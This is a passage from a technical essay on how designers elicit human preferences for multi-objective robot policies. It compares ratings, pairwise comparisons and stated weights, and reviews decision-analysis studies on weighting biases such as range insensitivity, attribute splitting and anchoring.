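Researchers often prefer comparisons because a rating depends on a scale in the user's head, which can shift. Suppose the robot's user rates C, with a utility of 6.4, early in the session and gives it a 6. Later the user becomes more generous and gives a 7 to everything above 6.0. Policy A, with a utility of 6.2, then gets a higher rating than C, even though the user prefers C. A direct comparison would avoid this mistake, because the user judges both policies at the same moment. How much ratings drift in this way is uncertain. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no study that had measured how fatigue biases people's labels in reinforcement learning.

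The painting study provides some of the best support for comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts produce the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But for each quality, an expert rated a painting once and compared it with others about 24 times. The comparisons took 108 hours in total, while the ratings took 7. Practice may also have improved agreement on the comparisons, since the experts did them last.

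A fairer test matches each comparison with the two ratings that would answer the same question. Comparisons still did better, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.37, against 0.31 for ratings. The five-point scale may explain part of this gap, since 81% of one expert's scores were either 1 or 5, which leaves little room to tell good paintings apart. A finer scale might have narrowed the gap, as might rating each painting several times in the time that comparisons took.

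Theory does not settle whether comparisons are better than ratings either. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models a rater whose bias distorts the scale but keeps the options in the right order on average. In the paper's example, the average rating is the square of the true value, so values of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.04 and 0.09. The gap shrinks by half, and noise can hide it more easily. Comparisons have better guarantees when only the ratings are strongly biased, but this provable advantage disappears when comparisons have equally strong bias and noise. The case for comparisons therefore depends on whether people distort them less than ratings, which only experiments can test.

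Comparisons may also exaggerate trivial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges gave more weight to features such as tone when they compared two answers than when they scored a single answer. People comparing two policies might likewise give too much weight to a difference of a fraction of a point, though a test of language models can't establish that.

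High reliability would not prove that the answers were accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person's answers may hardly change from day to day, but they don't measure what the researchers wanted. Likewise, a robot user who always picked the faster policy to save effort would be perfectly consistent and transitive, and would rank the policies the same way in every format. The designers would choose A, even if the user cared enough about safety to be better off with B.

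For the same reason, discarding inconsistent answers can itself introduce bias. In a second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but there is no evidence in the data that the new verdicts were closer to the truth.

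## Asking people to state weights

A designer can ask for weights before computing any policies. The user has no options to read and gives one answer that covers every objective. A planner can then compute the best policy for those weights. Designers can also train a single policy that takes the weights as an extra input. They vary the weights during training so that the user can later change the policy's behavior by moving a slider. The delivery robot's user would give speed 60 points out of 100, and the robot would run policy B.

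Asking people to state weights works only if the user and the system mean the same thing by a weight of "60". Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several objectives, have studied this problem since the 1970s and found that the weights people state depend partly on how the analyst asks.

### Units and ranges

In a linear utility function, the ratio of the weights is an exchange rate between objectives. Weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety mean one point of speed is worth 1.5 points of safety. The user does not have to state this rate exactly, because B has the highest utility for any speed weight between 0.5 and 0.75.

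Suppose an engineer now records safety in units ten times smaller, so that every safety score grows tenfold. The robot and the user's preferences stay the same, but the weight of 0.6 selects a different policy:

| Policy | Speed | Safety in new units | Utility with weight 0.6 | Utility with weight 0.9375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| B | 8 | 50 | 24.8 | 10.6 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 31.6 | 10.0 |
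| D | 3 | 90 | 37.8 | 8.4 |

To express the same preference, the user would have to say 0.9375, because one point of speed is now worth 15 of the new safety units. The margin for error has also shrunk, since only weights between 0.909 and 0.968 select B. A user who rounded to the nearest 0.1 would say 0.9 and get C. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns environmental planners that the ranking of the options depends on the scales when the weights are fixed.

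Analysts often avoid the problem of units by converting each objective to a scale from 0, for the worst available option, to 1, for the best. The weights then depend on the range of the available options. Speed runs from 3 to 9 among the robot's four policies, and safety from 2 to 9. For this user, the full range of speed is worth 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and the full range of safety 7 × 0.4 = 2.8, so the weight on speed should be 3.6/6.4 = 0.56. If the designers removed D, the ranges would shrink to 3 for speed and 5 for safety, and the weight on speed should fall to 0.47. The user should then switch from calling speed the more important objective to calling safety more important, even though their preferences haven't changed.

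### How decision analysts ask for weights

In direct rating, the user gives each objective any number that reflects its importance, such as 9 for speed and 6 for safety. The analyst divides each number by the total to get 0.6 and 0.4. Point allocation is the same except that the numbers must add up to 100. In both methods, the user sees the range of values each objective can take only if the analyst includes it in the question.

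Swing weighting includes each objective's range in the question. The user imagines a policy with the worst level of every objective, here 3 for speed and 2 for safety, and picks the objective they would raise to its best level first. That improvement gets 100 points. The user then picks the next most valuable improvement, gives it fewer points, and continues until every objective has a score. The robot's user would give 100 points to raising speed from 3 to 9 and 78 to raising safety from 2 to 9. In SMART, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, the user instead starts by giving 10 points to the least important objective and scores the others upwards from there.

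In tradeoff matching, the user compares hypothetical policies instead of assigning points. The analyst describes one policy with the worst speed and the best safety (3, 9), and another with the worst safety and an adjustable speed. The user raises the speed of the second policy until the two seem equally good. The robot's user stops at 7.67, so 4.67 points of speed are worth 7 points of safety, which gives speed a weight of 0.6. With n objectives, the analyst needs n − 1 such answers. The analyst must also know how utility rises along each scale, because the calculation above assumes that every point of speed is worth the same.

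In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the user compares the objectives in pairs, saying which is more important and by how much. The user answers with phrases that correspond to numbers, from 1 for "equally important" through 3 for "slightly more" to 9 for "extremely more". The analyst treats these numbers as ratios between weights, enters them in a matrix, and usually takes its principal eigenvector as the weights. These weights reproduce the ratios exactly if the ratios are consistent, and are a compromise between them otherwise.

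For the 11 objectives in the Amsterdam traffic project, swing weighting would take 11 scores, tradeoff matching 10 adjustments and AHP 55 comparisons. AHP's scale also caps ratios at 9, so a user with consistent answers couldn't give any objective more than 9/19, or 47%, of the total weight, even if they cared about almost nothing else.

### Five methods, one person

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) asked 407 people, mostly students, to compare three jobs or careers they considered relevant. Participants chose two to five objectives, such as salary, and stated weights by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, tradeoff matching and AHP, in random order.

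The five methods picked the same best job for 69% of participants and put all three jobs in the same order for 56%. Any two methods agreed on the best job 75% to 89% of the time. Some of this disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency, because nobody used the same method twice. But the methods also differed systematically. The table shows how many times more weight participants gave to their most important objective than to the next one. The ranges are for the averages of four groups, which used different versions of AHP:

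| Method | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.2–1.5 |
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 |
| Tradeoff matching | 1.4–1.6 |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 |
| AHP, standard scale | 3.8–3.9 |

In the robot example, a ratio of 1.4 in favour of speed selects B, while a ratio of 3.8 selects A.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences largely to the numbers that people find convenient. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, as did 44% in SMART. This habit affects the weights differently because swing weighting starts at 100 and goes down, while SMART starts at 10 and goes up. Going from 100 to 90 makes one objective about 1.1 times as important as another, while going from 10 to 20 makes it twice as important.

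In AHP, people seem to have chosen phrases by their wording and ignored the numbers attached to them. The balanced scale attaches smaller ratios to most of the same phrases than the standard scale does, so that "slightly more important" means 1.5 instead of 3. People who were thinking in ratios would have chosen stronger phrases on the balanced scale, but participants used each phrase about as often on one scale as on the other. If the robot's user said "slightly more important", the balanced scale would give the correct weight of 0.6, while the standard scale would give 0.75, at which A and B tie.

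Tradeoff matching has the closest link to the theory, but participants found it difficult. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked people to compare every pair of objectives so that they could check consistency. Only 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had called every objective equally important. Another 35 gave an answer that implied a weight of zero, for example by saying that the highest salary was worth no more than the lowest. The task was unusually hard because people had to treat objectives such as job security as continuous scales. Participants were about equally satisfied with the final scores from all the methods, so asking about satisfaction would not have revealed which weights were wrong.

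### When ranges change but weights do not

To measure how well people adjust their weights to attribute ranges, analysts use an index that is 1 if the weights change as much as theory requires and 0 if they don't change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two methods and found that people adjusted too little with both. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the index in that study averaged 0.34 and varied from 0.17 to 0.75.

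The method makes a large difference. Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments, and Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for tradeoff matching. Fischer argues that people take ranges into account more when they have to compare a change in one objective with a change in another. Displaying the ranges may not be enough. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed them to only some AHP users and found no difference in the weights, although all the users had seen the ranges earlier in the session.

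Monat constructed an example to show how much the error can matter. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and three other objectives 0.1 each, then compares three cars that cost almost the same. The analyst rescales each objective so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10. The last three rows give each car's total score:

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
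| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total, no adjustment for range | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total, index of 0.62 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Total, full adjustment | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Without any adjustment, the Cavalier wins because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord, although it is worse on everything else. It still wins narrowly if the buyer adjusts as well as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting. Monat acknowledges that too little adjustment often leaves the final choice unchanged. Too little adjustment becomes a problem when the options hardly differ on the objective with the most weight, which could easily happen with policies if, for example, designers had already discarded every unsafe one.

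People may adjust so little because the numbers express general values, such as "safety matters most to me", and were never meant as exchange rates. Another possible explanation is that people already have a range in mind. *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) covers early experiments in which, according to Monat, the range had a negligible effect. Monat also describes a later series by Beattie and Baron that supports the second explanation. Range had no effect in five of their six experiments. The exception used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not connect with anything they knew. A robot's "safety score" may be equally unfamiliar, in which case users would depend more on the range the designers display.

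Monat proposes that the analyst build each objective's scale from the best and worst values the user can imagine, so that the user doesn't have to adjust their weights. For three televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200, a buyer might give $4,000 a 10 and $6,000 a 0. The prices then score between 4.0 and 4.75, instead of filling the whole scale from 0 to 10. If 0 and 10 are the user's own extremes, the robot's scores out of ten already work this way, and removing D would not change the weight of 0.6.

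Monat also argues against combining such scales with swing weights, because this would correct for the range twice. The double correction occurs only if the user judges improvements over the range of the available options. If the question is about moving from the user's own worst value to their own best, the weights and scales match.

### Splitting an objective

Designers also influence the weights by deciding what counts as one objective. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) found that people give an objective more total weight when the analyst divides it into more detailed parts. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) lists five experiments on splitting, all of which found that it changed the weights.

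Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suppose that people start by weighting everything equally and then adjust too little towards their real preferences. If the robot's user adjusts only halfway, then with two objectives the user starts at 50 points for speed and stops at 55, short of their real preference of 60. These weights still select B. If the designers split safety into the safety of people and the safety of property, the user starts at 33.3 points for speed and stops at 46.7. The two kinds of safety together get the other 53.3 points, and the weights select C.

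The designers can also use the model to correct for the starting point. Splitting safety lowered the user's starting point by 16.7 points and the answer by 8.3, so half of the starting point remains in each answer. The designers can subtract half of 50 from 55, which leaves 30, and double it to recover 60. This correction requires both sets of weights and assumes that the user adjusts by the same proportion each time.

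Warning people seems to help less. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite this study as one of two in which splitting still affected the weights of people who were told to avoid the bias.

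Group averages can exaggerate how many people behave this way. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that averages over many people tend towards equal weights. If one person gives speed 90 of 100 points and another gives it 10, the average is 50, although neither thinks the objectives are equally important. With three objectives, each average would tend towards a third, so splitting one objective into two could raise its total average weight even if no individual started from equal weights.

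Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 real environmental and energy cases and found no evidence that people tend to give all objectives equal weight. They did find signs of a related problem when people first weighted a few broad objectives and then divided each weight among its parts. If a broad objective has fewer parts, each part gets a larger share of its weight. Suppose the robot's user gave speed and safety 50 points each, and the designers had split safety into five parts but left speed whole. Speed would get 50 points, and each part of safety would get an average of 10.

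*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) found that 146 students choosing a means of public transport tended towards equal weights. The tendency was weaker with AHP than with point allocation, SMART or swing weighting. This doesn't mean AHP is more accurate, because its standard scale pushes weights apart whether or not the user feels strongly.

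### Correcting for the starting point

The number or level from which the user starts can also distort the weights. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei et al., 2022) examines this problem in SMART and swing weighting and compares both with the best-worst method. In that method, the user compares the most important objective with all the others, and then all the others with the least important one. The best-worst method gave more weight to important objectives and less to unimportant ones than the other two did.

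Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, applied the idea to tradeoff matching. They had 336 people choose an apartment by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. In one version, participants improved their most important objective from its worst level until the change balanced a full improvement in each of the others in turn. Stopping too soon understates the value of the other improvement. The robot's user, for example, might stop at a speed of 7 instead of 7.67, which would raise the weight on speed from 0.60 to 0.64. In the other version, participants adjusted each objective until it balanced a full improvement in the least important one, so stopping too soon overstates the value of the objective being adjusted.

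The average weights differed as Sun and colleagues had predicted:

| Objective | Adjusting the most important objective | Balancing against the least important | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The combined method finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it reduces the bias. But a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them, regardless of which set is more accurate. With three objectives, the combined weight of the least important one also necessarily equals its weight in the second version. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment shows that the choice of reference objective matters, but not that the combined weights are more accurate.

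The average differences of 0.02 to 0.06 would rarely change the choice between the robot's policies, but for one participant the two versions differed by 0.66 on the middle objective. Sun and colleagues also excluded 104 of the 440 people they recruited because these participants did not finish or gave unusable answers. Some of the unusable answers were to questions about how utility rises along each scale, questions that tradeoff matching also requires.

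### Comparing and ranking objectives by name

Some systems ask which objectives matter more without asking for numbers. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) asked 100 people to guide a robot across a grid while keeping the route short, avoiding danger and collecting packages. Participants entered percentages, rated the importance of each objective, compared the objectives by name, and compared routes that were each best for a single objective.

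The last two questions are similar but give different information. A user who says only that they prefer "speed" to "safety" tells the robot's designers little unless the designers know which changes the user has in mind. If the user prefers A, the fastest policy, to D, the safest, the designers can infer that the user's weight on speed is above 0.538, because the user has seen what each policy offers.

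Chen, Boggess and colleagues converted each person's answers into weights using all four methods, rather than deciding which one was right, and recorded the lowest and highest weight for each objective. The system then computed a plan that can allow several actions at the same point, as long as the expected result on every objective stays within the limits these weights imply. For instance, if the four methods put the robot user's weight on speed between 0.45 and 0.7, both B and C would remain possible. If a fire blocked one route, a rescue robot could switch to another without asking the person again.

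Participants preferred a route based on their answers over an arbitrary route 63% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The arbitrary route did not fit the participant's weights, so this was an easy test to pass. Participants found plans with several permitted routes more informative than a single route (71%) and slightly more satisfying (56%), but did not significantly prefer them overall. The study does not compare the four methods with each other. An interval protects against disagreements between methods but not against errors they share, and the true weight may lie outside it.

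People also name priorities without a prompt, as when someone asks for a "cheap and clean hotel". Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, treat such a request as a ranking of the user's top m objectives. They apply the Plackett–Luce model to the objectives instead of the options, so objectives with larger weights are more likely to come first. After t requests, the error in the estimated weights is at most of the order of

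D × √(log t / (m × t)),

where D is the number of objectives. A user who named four priorities each time instead of one would halve this limit.

However, Cao and colleagues prove that rankings alone cannot always identify the best option. Adding the same amount to every weight leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged, but it can change which option is best. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot's user would name speed first 55% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0 would do the same, but the first user needs B and the second needs A. In the worst case, a system that learns only from rankings keeps making the same mistake, so the total utility it loses grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

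Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would remove this ambiguity only if the designers knew how noisy the rankings were. Someone with weights of 1 and 0 who answered with five times as much noise would also name speed first 55% of the time.

Cao and colleagues propose combining the rankings with a numerical utility that the system observes after each choice. The rankings show how the weights differ from one another, and the observed utilities determine their overall level. After T decisions, the total loss is on the order of √(T log T), compared with √T × log T for an earlier method that did not use rankings. Their method also lost the least utility in simulations based on hotel and beer reviews.

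All the users in these tests were simulated. In one version, one language model turned known preferences into requests and another turned the requests back into rankings. By default, the simulated users ranked every objective, up to 20 of them, while the request for a cheap and clean hotel names only two. The results therefore show what the method could do with detailed priorities, which real people may not provide.

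### Weights that people can inspect and correct

Despite these biases, stated weights have the advantage that people can read and dispute them. The robot's designers can tell the user, "You would give up 1.5 points of safety for one point of speed." If this sounds wrong, the user can change the number directly. A user who disagrees with weights inferred from comparisons usually has to answer more questions until the estimate changes.

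Weights can also help an organisation justify a decision. A reservoir's operators could publish how much flood risk they accept for a given amount of electricity, and downstream farmers could object to that figure. A list of 50 comparisons would be harder to debate. Marttunen and colleagues note that many recent projects use decision analysis to help people communicate and reach agreement, as well as to choose an option. Published weights need their units and ranges, since "60% for electricity" alone could describe almost any exchange rate.

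Designers can also check whether an error in a stated weight would matter. If the robot's user states a weight of 0.6, the designers can report that B is best from 0.5 to 0.75 without asking more. If the user says 0.72, which is close to 0.75, it is worth asking the user to compare A and B. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one weighting method and asking more questions than the calculation strictly needs. Comparing policies also reveals preferences that no weights can express, such as a preference for the robot's policy E. Specialists with firm limits may do better to state bounds.

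People may feel better represented by a model learned from their comparisons than by rules they write themselves. In the 2019 WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food. Participants built one model of who should receive a donation by comparing possible recipients, and another by writing explicit rules. Most then chose the model learned from comparisons as the one that represented them better. If a learned model is linear, designers can also show its weights to the user and invite corrections.
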